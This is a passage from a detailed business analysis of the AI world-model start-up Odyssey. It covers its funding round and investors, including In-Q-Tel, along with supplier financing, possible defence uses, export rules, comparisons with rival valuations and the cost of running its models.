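The Next Web also qualified its interpretation, calling the deal "diversification, not a divorce". It cited Tech Funding News, which found it unclear whether Odyssey believed in Amazon's chips or had simply been offered better terms. A customer with two suppliers can also bargain with both.

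Odyssey's later decision to train Odyssey-3 on Trainium3 is much better evidence that it is shifting away from Nvidia than its investor list is. Moving a large training run to Trainium takes months of engineering, while a company can accept AMD's money without buying any AMD chips.

### Does circular financing inflate demand?

Critics think that when suppliers fund their own customers, demand for AI chips looks stronger than it is. In October 2025 the short-seller Jim Chanos asked why sellers were subsidising buyers if demand for computing was really unlimited. That November Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, argued that suppliers were funding almost all customers and that demand from final users was tiny.

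Chanos was responding to AMD's agreement with OpenAI, which reverses the usual direction of investment by giving the customer shares in the chipmaker. AMD issued OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares. OpenAI earns the first portion when it deploys one gigawatt of AMD's chips, and more as its purchases approach six gigawatts, if AMD's share price also reaches certain targets. At the $547 per share implied by the World Labs deal, 160 million shares would be worth about $88 billion. Under US accounting rules, shares given to a customer in this way generally count as a discount, so AMD cannot report the full price of the chips as revenue.

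Such deals became more common in 2026. AMD announced another six-gigawatt agreement, this one with Meta, that also has a "performance-based structure". AMD then committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which plans to deploy up to two gigawatts of AMD's chips. The largest AI labs often receive money or shares from their suppliers, as in these agreements and Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI.

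OpenAI and Anthropic also have paying customers who use the computing, so these investments do not show that the demand is false. The danger is that if investors lost confidence in AI labs, the labs would buy fewer chips just as the suppliers' shares in them lost value. Telephone equipment makers had a similar experience around 2001, when customers they had lent money to went bankrupt. Suppliers that hold shares are in some ways more exposed than those lenders, since shareholders are paid last when a company fails.

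Odyssey's round is a weak example of this problem because its lead investor, Natural Capital, is a financial firm with no chips or cloud services to sell. In the press release, Natural Capital partner Jay Zaveri attributed the investment to Odyssey's research direction, technical leadership and execution. If Natural Capital negotiated the price, as lead investors normally do, it had to justify that price by the value of the shares alone. It may still have accepted a higher price because it knew Amazon would supply computing and help with sales.

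The financial investors also limit how much of the money can be circular. If Amazon invested $50 million and Odyssey spent $155 million, half of the round, at AWS, at most $50 million of that revenue would be Amazon's own money coming back. The other $105 million would come from investors who do not benefit from AWS's sales.

The amounts are also too small to affect the suppliers' accounts. AMD's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.5 billion, so the entire round equals about two and a half days of its sales. Nvidia told critics in November 2025 that its investments in general were small compared with its revenue. That defence is weaker for the industry as a whole, because some deals, such as Amazon's with OpenAI, are large.

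Odyssey also gets computing power, which it would need whoever owned it. Li said that World Labs' growing need for computing was a reason to join AMD, even though World Labs had raised $1 billion that year. A supplier that owns shares in a start-up has an extra reason to keep it supplied during a shortage. But Odyssey becomes more dependent on Amazon with each program it writes specifically for Trainium.

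### What competition authorities have said

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on much larger partnerships of this kind, including Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The staff found that the labs had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud. They warned that such agreements could make it harder for a lab to change suppliers, reduce other companies' access to computing and skilled workers, and give the cloud company sensitive information about the lab.

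Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that Amazon's investment in Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation. Anthropic's British turnover was no more than £70 million, and the two companies together did not reach the required 25% share of supply in any relevant market. A small stake in a company of Odyssey's size is even less likely to prompt an investigation.

On paper, the American report's concern about switching applies less to Odyssey than to the labs the report covered, because AWS is only Odyssey's "preferred" provider. The concern about sensitive information applies more directly, because Odyssey works closely with Annapurna and Amazon develops its own AI models.

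## Why did In-Q-Tel invest, and what could governments do with the models?

In-Q-Tel invests public money in companies whose products could help US intelligence and security agencies. It took part in Odyssey's Series B, but neither it nor Odyssey announced how much it invested. In-Q-Tel probably cared less about a financial return than about getting an early, close view of world models. Governments could use the models to train people, generate pictures of rare events and test drones. How useful the models would be depends on how often they show something that isn't there.

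### How In-Q-Tel works

The CIA set up In-Q-Tel in 1999, when start-ups had overtaken the government in information technology but mostly avoided federal contracts. In-Q-Tel is a non-profit with its own trustees, and its *Our history* states that it is not part of the CIA. But a charter and annual contracts bind it to the agency, according to the tax filing in Siviq's *In Q Tel Inc*. In-Q-Tel also works for the FBI, the National Security Agency, US Central Command and the British and Australian intelligence services, among others.

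RAND, a research institute that studied In-Q-Tel for the Pentagon in 2014, describes how a typical deal works. An office inside the CIA collects problems that the agency's officers need to solve. In-Q-Tel's specialists work out what kind of product could help, look for companies that already sell something close to it, and examine their technology and finances. In-Q-Tel then invests alongside private investors, usually on terms those investors have negotiated.

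In-Q-Tel often pays for a work programme instead of paying cash for shares. The programme is a contract to adapt a company's product for an agency, and In-Q-Tel also receives warrants for shares worth 20% of the contract. A $2.5 million contract would bring warrants for $500,000 of shares. If the prototype works, the agency buys the product with its own money through its normal purchasing process.

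*Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (German, 2025) gives an example of what the companies gain from this. Altaeros's self-flying blimp, which carried a communications antenna, ripped apart during a demonstration for a government agency. The agency suggested buying stronger fabric from a military supplier, and the next version worked.

In-Q-Tel usually spends $500,000 to $3 million on a deal that includes a work programme, and $250,000 to $500,000 when it only buys shares. In the year to March 2025 it received $114.2 million in contributions and grants, spent $134.1 million and employed 206 people. Contributions were $56.5 million in the year to March 2011, according to ProPublica's *In Q Tel Inc*. In-Q-Tel does not disclose how much it has invested since 1999, but German estimates the total to be at least $1.8 billion. It has backed more than 800 companies, some of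 them in secret.

It is hard to tell how much the agencies have gained. In-Q-Tel counts some 500 technologies passed to government, but that number does not show how many the agencies still use. Institutional Investor's *The Intelligence Investor*, written a few years after the fund began, reported that companies had delivered more than 50 technologies to the CIA, of which 30 were in trials and only seven in regular use. Nextgov's *CIA's In-Q-Tel still proving its worth* (2001) reported that a review ordered by Congress had concluded that year that In-Q-Tel's model "makes sense". The review also found that the CIA had not defined its needs clearly enough for anyone to judge the results, according to Route Fifty's *Study says CIA's In-Q-Tel is on right track, but needs fine-tuning* (2001).

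### The stake in Odyssey

In-Q-Tel's *IQT Quarterly Recap Spring 2026* lists Odyssey as a new portfolio company and mentions robotics and "immersive training" as applications. Neither the recap nor Odyssey's announcement of the round mentions the size of In-Q-Tel's investment, a work programme or a government customer.

In-Q-Tel had committed to the round by 3 April, according to *Odyssey Investment Opportunity* (2026), an email in which the venture firm Thursday Ventures offered its own investors part of the deal. In-Q-Tel therefore decided to invest before Odyssey-2 Max came out on 21 April and six months before Odyssey-3 did, though its specialists may have seen unreleased work. The email lists "intelligence applications" among the uses of Odyssey's models, but "intelligence" could mean artificial intelligence rather than spying.

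The email also gives a valuation of $1.1 billion before the new money, which strongly suggests that the $1.45 billion figure is post-money. The planned total was already $325 million, including $125 million from Natural Capital, so the last $15 million was probably part of the original plan, regardless of when it arrived.

If In-Q-Tel invested its usual $500,000 to $3 million, it owns between 0.03% and 0.2% of Odyssey at the $1.45 billion valuation. In its early years, In-Q-Tel typically took between 3% and 20% of a company. A 3% stake in Odyssey would have cost $43.5 million, more than a third of the contributions In-Q-Tel received in its latest reported year.

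In-Q-Tel probably invested in Odyssey to follow the technology from inside. It describes its share-only investments as a "critical window into new technologies", and one CIA official told In-Q-Tel's chief executive, Steve Bowsher, that the fund's value lay partly in "no surprises". Agencies may also want to know how convincing simulated video has become because an adversary could use it to deceive them. German explains that In-Q-Tel often helps companies that are too small to interest ordinary venture investors, but that can't be the reason here because Odyssey had no trouble raising money.

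Odyssey gets introductions to agencies that start-ups find hard to approach, and advice on selling to them. Private investors also treat In-Q-Tel's technical review as an endorsement.

### From Keyhole to Google Earth

In-Q-Tel's best-known success, Keyhole, also let people explore a simulated place. In-Q-Tel invested about $2 million in the company in February 2003. Keyhole's EarthViewer software let users fly over a three-dimensional globe covered with satellite and aerial photographs. The customer was the agency that made maps for the US military, then called NIMA. In-Q-Tel (2003) quoted one of its directors as saying that the Pentagon was using the software within two weeks. Google bought Keyhole in 2004 and turned the product into Google Earth.

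Like Keyhole, Odyssey used ideas from video games and had civilian customers in mind. Keyhole sold to estate agents and television networks, and Odyssey's first major business partner was a gaming company, according to Thursday Ventures.

But Keyhole's EarthViewer retrieved photographs, whereas Odyssey's models generate images. If EarthViewer showed a bridge, a camera had photographed it, and the worst likely errors were that the picture was old or slightly misplaced. An analyst could check the date and the original. A world model may show a bridge because rivers in its training video often had bridges, and the analyst has no original to check.

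The deals also differ. Keyhole had a finished product and a customer at war, and In-Q-Tel's money paid for specific engineering work, such as making the software work with government map data. Odyssey has announced no comparable customer, and In-Q-Tel's usual maximum investment of $3 million is about 1% of the round.

### Training and rehearsal

Odyssey clearly wants defence customers. Cameron offered Odyssey-2 Max in private beta to partners in several fields, including defence. Military agencies are also buying other kinds of AI. *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026) reports that US Special Operations Command has commissioned a prototype to help with joint campaigns, though such a system need not contain a world model. In-Q-Tel has suggested only one security use for Odyssey, immersive training, and has not announced a project to develop it.

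Training in an invented place is the easiest case. For example, soldiers could practise calming a nervous crowd in a market. The stalls can be anywhere, but the people have to react plausibly. If a simulated crowd always backs away when a soldier raises a hand, the soldier learns a habit that could be dangerous in a real market.

Rehearsing an operation in a particular building is much harder. An agency might give the model a few photographs of the outside and ask for a simulation that a team can walk through. The doors, stairs and lines of sight would have to match the real building, and a corridor would have to stay the same length when someone returned to it. Odyssey's main models do not store the building's geometry, so they could get these details wrong even where the photographs show them.

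The rooms that no photograph shows are a bigger problem. Suppose the building has 20 hidden features, such as which way a door opens, and the model guesses each one correctly 90% of the time. The chance that it gets all 20 right is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

or 12%, if the guesses are independent. A blank area on a plan at least warns the team to be careful. A realistic room encourages them to practise a movement that may take them into a wall.

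An agency could reduce the danger by scanning what it can and using a world model only for the people and moving objects. Another company in In-Q-Tel's portfolio, Bounce Imaging, makes a softball-sized camera that a soldier throws into a room before entering. The camera shows the room as it is, though it can't help with a rehearsal weeks earlier.

The current models would also limit how long a rehearsal could last and how many people could take part. Odyssey promises only "120+" seconds for Odyssey-2 Max, and Agora-1 lets at most four people share a simulation.

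### Rare scenes for recognition systems

A world model could also produce pictures for training another AI system. Suppose an agency wants software that finds a certain missile launcher in aerial photographs but has only 20 real pictures of it. The model could generate thousands more, showing the launcher in snow, under trees or half hidden by a net.

The places in these pictures can be invented, but the launcher's proportions, number of wheels and shadow must match the real vehicle's, because the recognition system will learn whatever the pictures have in common. If the world model draws a faint bright edge round every launcher, the system may learn to look for that edge. It could then miss real launchers and flag ordinary lorries whose edges are lit by the sun.

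Small increases in the false-alarm rate matter because launchers are rare. Suppose 10 of a million photographs show one, and the system wrongly flags one photograph in a thousand. Analysts receive about 1,000 false alarms and at most 10 real finds. If the invented edge raises the error rate to one in a hundred, they receive about 10,000 false alarms and still at most 10 real finds.

The agency can test the finished system on real photographs that it kept out of the training, but the shortage that makes generated pictures attractive also limits this test. The agency has only 20 real photographs, and even if the system recognises the launchers in all of them, it could still miss about 14% of other launchers (1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14, at 95% confidence).

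Many military sensors produce radar or infrared images, which depend on how surfaces reflect radio waves or give off heat. A model can't learn this well from ordinary video, so an agency would probably have to supply its own recordings and pay for more training, which a work programme could cover.

### Testing and guiding drones

Odyssey-3 has already guided drones indoors. A defence agency could use such a model to test a drone's control software in simulation or to help fly the drone.

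Testing a drone in simulation requires accurate forces as well as convincing pictures. A drone 60 centimetres wide has 20 centimetres to spare on each side when it flies through the middle of a window one metre wide. If the model predicts that a gust will push the drone 15 centimetres sideways, but a real gust pushes it 25, the drone will pass the simulated test and hit the frame in a real flight. Most video shows wind only through its effects on trees, smoke and dust, so the model has little direct evidence of its strength. Engineers would need to compare simulated flights with recorded ones before trusting the results.

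When the model guides a real drone, new camera images keep correcting its predictions, but missing visual information can still be dangerous. A thin wire may vanish when the encoder compresses the image. The model may also predict that the yard behind a wall is empty because most yards in its training video were. That prediction is useful for planning a route, but an operator who mistook it for camera footage could endanger people. Any system used near weapons would have to keep predictions visibly separate from camera images.

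Cameron's plan to run robots' models in the cloud is a poor fit for military drones, because an enemy can jam their radio links. Odyssey-3's parameters would take up 28 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a small drone would probably have to carry a smaller model.

### Secrecy and the use of data

No government customer for Odyssey has been announced, but that is only weak evidence that it has none. The head of an In-Q-Tel-backed company that makes a communicator worn on a back tooth told German in an interview that he could not say who bought it. Journalists sometimes have to go to court for such information, even about much larger companies. Biddle (2026) did so to report on the military's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

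In-Q-Tel publishes only part of its portfolio and does not release its governing documents. Critics have also objected to its exemption from normal purchasing rules, its executives' pay and its trustees' ties to companies it backs. Bowsher received $3.96 million in the year to March 2025. Sue Gordon, who led the effort to create the fund at the CIA, answered that the head of a large arms company earns far more and that critics ignore what In-Q-Tel has made possible. Trustees with a conflict of interest must disclose it and stay out of the decision, unless the other trustees grant a waiver.

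Military use also raises a problem with training data, because someone who agreed to film housework for a future cleaning robot may object to helping train soldiers. Odyssey aims to build a general model for many fields, so the same footage could contribute to both. A supplier could forbid military use in its licence, but Odyssey would then have to train a separate model without that footage, because engineers can't reliably remove its influence from a trained model. Cameron openly lists defence among the industries Odyssey hopes to change, which warns new suppliers and partners but does little for people in videos already online.

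### How much influence a small stake brings

In-Q-Tel normally gets the right to send an observer who can join the discussion at board meetings. According to RAND, In-Q-Tel usually has no power to force the sale of a company. If these terms apply to Odyssey, In-Q-Tel can learn a lot about the company's plans but can't direct them.

In-Q-Tel can still influence a company by leading it to customers. Bounce Imaging did about $1 million of business a year before In-Q-Tel invested in 2018, and expected $15 million in 2025, much of it from the US military. A company that grows this way has good reason to build what the military asks for. Odyssey is under less pressure to do so because it has $310 million and customers in other fields, but a large defence contract could change its priorities more than any observer could.

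Privacy critics worried in In-Q-Tel's early years that the CIA might hide "trapdoors" for spying in commercial software. Gilman Louie, then In-Q-Tel's chief executive, replied that this would destroy the benefit of the fund's work, since nobody would buy from its companies. That is a good reason not to hide trapdoors, but a customer such as a car factory or hospital can't verify from outside that there are none. It would do better to find out where Odyssey processes its video and who has access to it.

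### Staff in London and Zurich

Odyssey's European offices would complicate military work. Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export, even inside an American office. Odyssey's general models probably come under the lighter rules for civilian products, but a version adapted for a military customer could come under the much stricter rules for arms.

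London poses fewer difficulties than Zurich. The United States has relaxed some arms-export rules for approved organisations in Britain, and In-Q-Tel has an office in London and works with British intelligence. Switzerland has no such arrangement and has its own controls on military exports. Odyssey could keep a defence version on separate computers and let only authorised staff in the United States work on it. That would be expensive for such a small company, especially if the person who best understands a fault in the model works in Zurich.

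## Is $1.45 billion a reasonable price?

Odyssey was cheap compared with other world model companies. Investors valued similar start-ups at $2 billion or more, and AMD and Amazon later spent billions of dollars on two of them. The price is much harder to justify by revenue, which Odyssey has not published, though it has licensed Odyssey-3 to more than ten customers. It would need revenue of about $70 million to $90 million a year for its price-to-revenue ratio to match those of other fast-growing AI companies.

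### What investors paid for its rivals

| Company | Latest deal or talks | Sum | Valuation | Staff | Main products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odyssey | Series B, June 2026 | $310 million | $1.45 billion | About 55 | Odyssey-3, for simulation and control |
| Runway | Funding round, February 2026 | $315 million | $5.3 billion | About 385 | Video tools, GWM world models |
| AMI Labs | Reported talks, June 2026 | Not known | €3 billion (about $3.5 billion) | Not known | None at the time of the talks |
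| Generalist AI | Funding round, June 2026 | $400 million | $2 billion | Not known | Models for robots |
| General Intuition | Funding round, September 2026 | $220 million | $6.2 billion | Not known | Models trained on video games |
| Emulate | Reported talks, September 2026 | Up to $700 million | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Decart | Amazon bought its software and hired its team, November 2026 | About $7.5 billion, reported | About $4 billion in May | Not known | Oasis, Lucy, software that speeds up chips |
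| World Labs | Sale to AMD, agreed September 2026 | $8.2 billion in shares | $5 billion in February | About 70 | Marble, Atlas |

The figures for Runway's round and the talks at AMI Labs come from The Next Web. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, launched AMI Labs in March. AMI Labs may have closed a round since the talks, because Huxiu's *世界模型小天才，套现500亿离场* (2026) lists it among the companies that still attract investors. Runway's staff number is an estimate based on TMTPost's *Runway ARR 突破 2 亿美元*, which reports more than $200 million in annual recurring revenue and about $520,000 per employee.

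The fairest comparison is with two other deals from the same month. Generalist AI raised $400 million at a $2 billion valuation, as Dotson (2026) reported on 4 June in *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*. General Intuition was seeking about $300 million at just over $2 billion when Dina (2026) described its talks on 18 June in *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data*. It raised $320 million at $2.3 billion. All three companies raised similar sums, and Odyssey's investors got the lowest valuation.

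General Intuition's valuation then rose to 2.7 times that level in about three months, according to Takahashi's *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation* (2026). Sales are unlikely to explain the rise. The company's research demo could generate footage of only one game, and only a few customers were testing a commercial version, according to HedgeCo.Net's *General Intuition Closed a $220 Million Round at a $6.2 Billion Valuation* (2026).

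General Intuition's data may explain more of the difference in valuation. The company trains on clips from its sister company Medal, where players are on course to upload three billion videos a year, and it has records of the players' actions for billions of clips. OpenAI reportedly offered $500 million to get this data. Odyssey buys much of its labelled video from suppliers that can sell the same recordings to its competitors, so a lower valuation than General Intuition's seems fair.

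Decart is a less useful comparison than its price suggests, because Amazon bought software that gets more work out of each chip and left Decart's world model, Oasis, behind. Amazon did not disclose what it paid. The reported figure of about $7.5 billion comes from Dina (2026), *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn*. Anthropic had earlier shown interest at $6 billion but withdrew in September, according to CBINEWS's *亚马逊7.5亿美元买下Decart核心资产，它能提升AI模型效率* (2026).

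Huxiu calls this ironic, since world models are the most fashionable part of Decart's business, and asks whether start-ups in the field still have a future. The omission is awkward for Odyssey because Decart's *The Live AI Lab the World Runs On* advertises Oasis for robots, driverless cars, factories and drones, which are also Odyssey's markets. But Amazon hired the researchers who built Oasis and already owned part of Odyssey, so it may have seen no need to buy the model as well. The $7.5 billion is better evidence of what Amazon will pay for cheaper computing than of what a world model is worth.

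All these prices also reflect the same investor enthusiasm for world models. Hawke said in June that investors had barely understood world models when Odyssey raised its seed money, and that opinion flipped around November 2025, as Air Street Press reported. If investors have since become too enthusiastic, they have overpaid for the whole group, and Odyssey could be overpriced even if it looks cheap compared with its rivals.

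### How Genie limits what Odyssey can charge

Genie, Google DeepMind's world model, has no market price of its own because investors cannot buy shares in it separately from the rest of Alphabet. It can still lower the valuations of other companies that build world models.

Suppose a robotics company thinks an hour of simulation is worth $10 with Odyssey's model and $8 with Genie. If Google charged $2 an hour, the customer would be $6 better off with Genie. Odyssey would have to leave the customer at least as well off, so the most it could charge is

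$10 − ($8 − $2) = $4.

Google can afford to charge a low price for Genie because it can make money elsewhere, for example from cloud computing. It can also benefit from Genie without selling it. The Next Web reports that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, already uses the model. Odyssey is therefore unlikely to win Waymo as a customer, though it is one of the largest possible buyers of driving simulations.

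The closest thing to a price for Genie is the possible valuation of Emulate, a start-up run by former Genie researchers. *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) reported that Emulate was in talks in September to raise up to $700 million. If Emulate raised the full amount and its investors took the same share of the company as Odyssey's probably did, it would be worth about $3.3 billion. But investors would be paying for the researchers' skill, since Google keeps the model.

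### Licences, and the revenue that would justify the price

According to 송, Odyssey announced in December that it had licensed Odyssey-3 to more than ten major physical AI companies in about two months. That is quick for a model released on 8 October. But a licence can be anything from a free trial to a contract worth millions, and Odyssey has not published its terms. The only user Popa names is Flexion, the humanoid robot company, and it is not known whether Flexion pays.

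The investors also agreed to the price months before these licences existed. In June they could judge only a set of research models and the team behind them.

Investors often compare companies by dividing the valuation by annual revenue. Two AI companies that raised money in the autumn give a range:

- Modal, which rents out computing for AI software, reached $15.75 billion on annualised revenue of just over $1 billion, a multiple of nearly 16. Stanciuc (2026), in *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn*, reported the round.
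- Fal, which runs image and video models for other businesses, reached $16 billion, as Tech.eu's *Fal doubles valuation to $16B after $1.3B Series F* (2026) reported. AiSeek's *Fal Raises $1.3 Billion in Series F at $16 Billion Valuation* (2026) puts its annualised revenue earlier in the year at more than $800 million, a multiple of at most 20.

Odyssey would therefore need

$1,450 million ÷ 15.75 ≈ $92 million a year at Modal's multiple, or

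$1,450 million ÷ 20 ≈ $73 million a year at Fal's.

With ten licensees, that is $7 million to $9 million from each. A robotics company is unlikely to pay that much for an experiment, but it might if Odyssey-3 replaced much of the company's own data collection and model training.

Runway sells a product closer to Odyssey's, and its valuation is about 26 times the revenue it reported in September. At that multiple, Odyssey would need $55 million in revenue to justify its $1.45 billion valuation. But Runway's investors set their price in February, when its revenue was lower, so they paid a higher multiple.

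These multiples are generous. Modal was worth $4.65 billion five months before its October round, and a market downturn could lower the multiples just as fast. At ten times revenue, Odyssey would need $145 million in revenue to justify a $1.45 billion price.

Matching the June price would also give the investors no profit. For them to triple their money in four years, Odyssey would have to be worth at least $4.35 billion by then. At the multiples of Modal and Fal, it would need annual revenue of $218 million to $276 million, or more if it issues more shares in the meantime.

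### What an hour of play costs

The GoldenEye match ran on one Nvidia H100, which Hawke priced at about $1.50 an hour at the London conference in June. He roughly estimated that $30 a month would buy a consumer ten to fifteen hours of play, which Air Street Press compares to a Netflix subscription. If each player needs a whole chip, the monthly figures are as follows.

| Hours played | Cost of the chip | Left from $30 | Share left |
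|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $15.00 | $15.00 | 50% |
| 15 | $22.50 | $7.50 | 25% |
| 20 | $30.00 | Nothing | 0% |

The remainder has to cover staff, networks, research and marketing. An app store that kept 30% of the subscription would take $9, so Odyssey would lose $1.50 on the customer who plays for fifteen hours. The keenest players cost the most, and someone who played an hour a day would cost $45 a month. A streaming service spends little more on its heaviest users, because its films are already made and cost very little to send.

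Up to four people can share the chip in Agora-1, which lowers the cost to about 38 cents per player per hour when a match is full. Fifteen hours would then cost $5.63 and leave 81% of the subscription. But Odyssey also pays for rented chips when they are idle. If people play mainly in the evening and the chips are busy half the time, each hour of play costs twice as much.

When Odyssey-1 came out in May 2025, Cameron put the cost of serving it at $1 to $2 per user-hour, also on H100s, and wrote that the cost was falling fast. Hawke's $1.50 a year later is in the middle of that range. If several people share the chip, the cost per person has fallen; otherwise it seems not to have changed. The comparison is loose because the two models do such different things.

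Neither figure applies to Odyssey-3, which probably needs several chips for each live user. With four H100s, an hour would cost $6, and the $30 subscription would cover five hours with nothing left over. That is too expensive for most games but not for robotics. An hour of testing with a real robot takes up the machine and an engineer, so $6 for a good simulation would be a bargain.

### What $310 million buys

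At the same $1.50 an hour, one H100 costs

$1.50 × 8,760 hours = $13,140 a year,

and $310 million would rent about 23,600 of them for a year. That assumes Odyssey spent nothing on staff or data. For a more realistic budget, suppose it has 100 employees who cost $500,000 each a year, and the money has to last three years. Salaries take $150 million, and the remaining $160 million rents about 4,100 chips for the whole period. Odyssey trained Odyssey-2 Max on several hundred newer ones, so this is a big step up, though data and customers' simulations would use part of it.

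The $310 million would not bring Odyssey to the scale of the leading language models. Odyssey-3 is about a hundredth of their size. Training a model 100 times as large takes about 100 times the computation on the same video, and 10,000 times if the amount of video grows in proportion.

If Odyssey-2 Max was trained on 500 B200s for two months, and each B200 is equivalent to two H100s, the whole $310 million would buy about 140 times as much computation as that run used. The two months are a guess, because Odyssey has not published the length of the run. If Odyssey divided the increase evenly between a larger model and more video, each could grow about twelvefold (12 × 12 = 144). Starting from 14 or 15 billion parameters, the model would reach about 170 to 180 billion.

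The small scale of world models could still benefit the investors. If these models improve with size as language models did, Odyssey can afford the next large improvement with the money it has. But a model twelve times as large would also cost roughly twelve times as much to run, or $18 instead of $1.50. To limit this cost, Cameron plans to use each large model to train a new generation of small ones, which Odyssey would then use for customers.

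### The case for the price

The commercial argument for a general model is that many customers share the cost of training it. If training a good model cost $50 million, separate developers of models for robot arms, humanoids, cars, drones and games would each have to earn that back from one market, whereas Odyssey would need $10 million from each of the five. Odyssey-3 has worked in all five markets, at least in demonstrations. Each new kind of machine needs only a small decoder and some hours of examples, so adding a market should be fairly cheap.

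Cameron also sees language model companies as potential customers. They train their models partly by letting them act and rewarding success, and he thinks a world model could become the ultimate environment for this training. These companies have far larger budgets than robotics start-ups, but Odyssey has not announced any of them as a customer.

The larger hope is what Cameron called "a GPT-3 moment for the field" when he announced the round. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, was good enough for other companies to build products on, unlike its predecessor GPT-2. Hawke uses the comparison to mean the point at which a type of model stops being a research demonstration and creates commercial demand. He says world models are in "the GPT-2 era", with promising output and the first commercial experiments. If Odyssey is the first to reach the GPT-3 moment, $1.45 billion will look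 very low.

The investors may not need to wait for that. AMD paid $8.2 billion for World Labs, which had about 70 people. That is $117 million per employee, compared with $26 million at Odyssey's June valuation. Dina reported that AMD expects World Labs' knowledge of models to help shape AMD's future technology. Other chipmakers need such knowledge too, which gives them a reason to buy a company even if it has little revenue.

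### The case against

The history of GPT-3 is less encouraging about timing. About two and a half years passed between its release and that of ChatGPT, which brought language models to a mass market. The $310 million round could fund spending of $124 million a year for that long, but Hawke says Odyssey has not yet reached its equivalent of GPT-3.

Hawke's example of an early commercial experiment was Jasper, which used GPT-3 to write advertising copy. Jasper reached a valuation of $1.5 billion in October 2022, almost the same as Odyssey's. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and Jasper's customers could then get similar text for little or nothing. Odyssey is less exposed because it builds its own models, but a larger company could still offer a similar product for much less.

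Several companies could try. Nvidia already gives Cosmos 3 away. Cameron doubts that open models running on the machine itself will dominate, but customers can also run a free model in the cloud. Runway's *Research Papers* describes GWM Worlds 2, a research preview from September that generates 720p video with sound at 24 frames per second and responds to the user as it runs. Odyssey had shown these abilities only months earlier. Runway takes in $200 million a year from customers, which it can use to develop them further.

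Hawke's belief that general models win could also count against Odyssey. He said specialised legal models had not lasted because "Claude just got better", and he expects world models and language models to merge eventually. If they do, Odyssey will compete directly with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a world model without strong language abilities may be too specialised.

Demand from paying customers is also unproven. Decart's game Oasis attracted a million users in its first 72 hours in October 2024, according to Huxiu, but Decart has never disclosed its revenue or how many customers pay. In a June article about Odyssey, The Next Web described world models as a technology that "has yet to prove it pays".

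Conventional simulators will keep part of the market. Hawke advised anyone who needs precise turbulent flow to "use CFD", or computational fluid dynamics, which calculates the movement of air and water from physical equations. An aircraft maker needs a number it can check, which a plausible picture of a wing doesn't provide. Hawke thinks neural simulators are better for crowds, contact between objects and other complex real-world situations where nobody can write down all the rules. Robots and cars often face such situations, so the market left for neural simulators is still large.

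### What chance of success does the price imply?

A simple bet gives a sense of how optimistic the investors had to be. Suppose Odyssey either sells for as much as World Labs or fails and leaves nothing. The investors break even on average if the chance of the sale is

$1.45 billion ÷ $8.2 billion ≈ 18%.

Investors could not have known about AMD's purchase in June. If Odyssey would either reach $5 billion, World Labs' valuation in February, or become worthless, they needed a 29% chance of success to break even at $1.45 billion.

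Venture investors want to do more than break even. If they aim to double their money on average and expect later rounds to reduce their stake by a fifth, they need about a 44% chance of an $8.2 billion sale. That is high for a company with no published revenue and competitors as large as Google and Nvidia. An 18% chance is easier to believe, given the quality of Odyssey's team and how much chip and cloud companies have since paid for similar teams.

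The real odds are probably somewhat better, because a failed company is seldom worth nothing. If the new shares carry the usual right to be repaid first, a sale for only $310 million could return the Series B investors' money in full and leave nothing for founders and employees with ordinary shares. Ordinary shares are therefore worth less than the new ones, but the $1.45 billion valuation prices them all the same, so it somewhat overstates what the company was worth.
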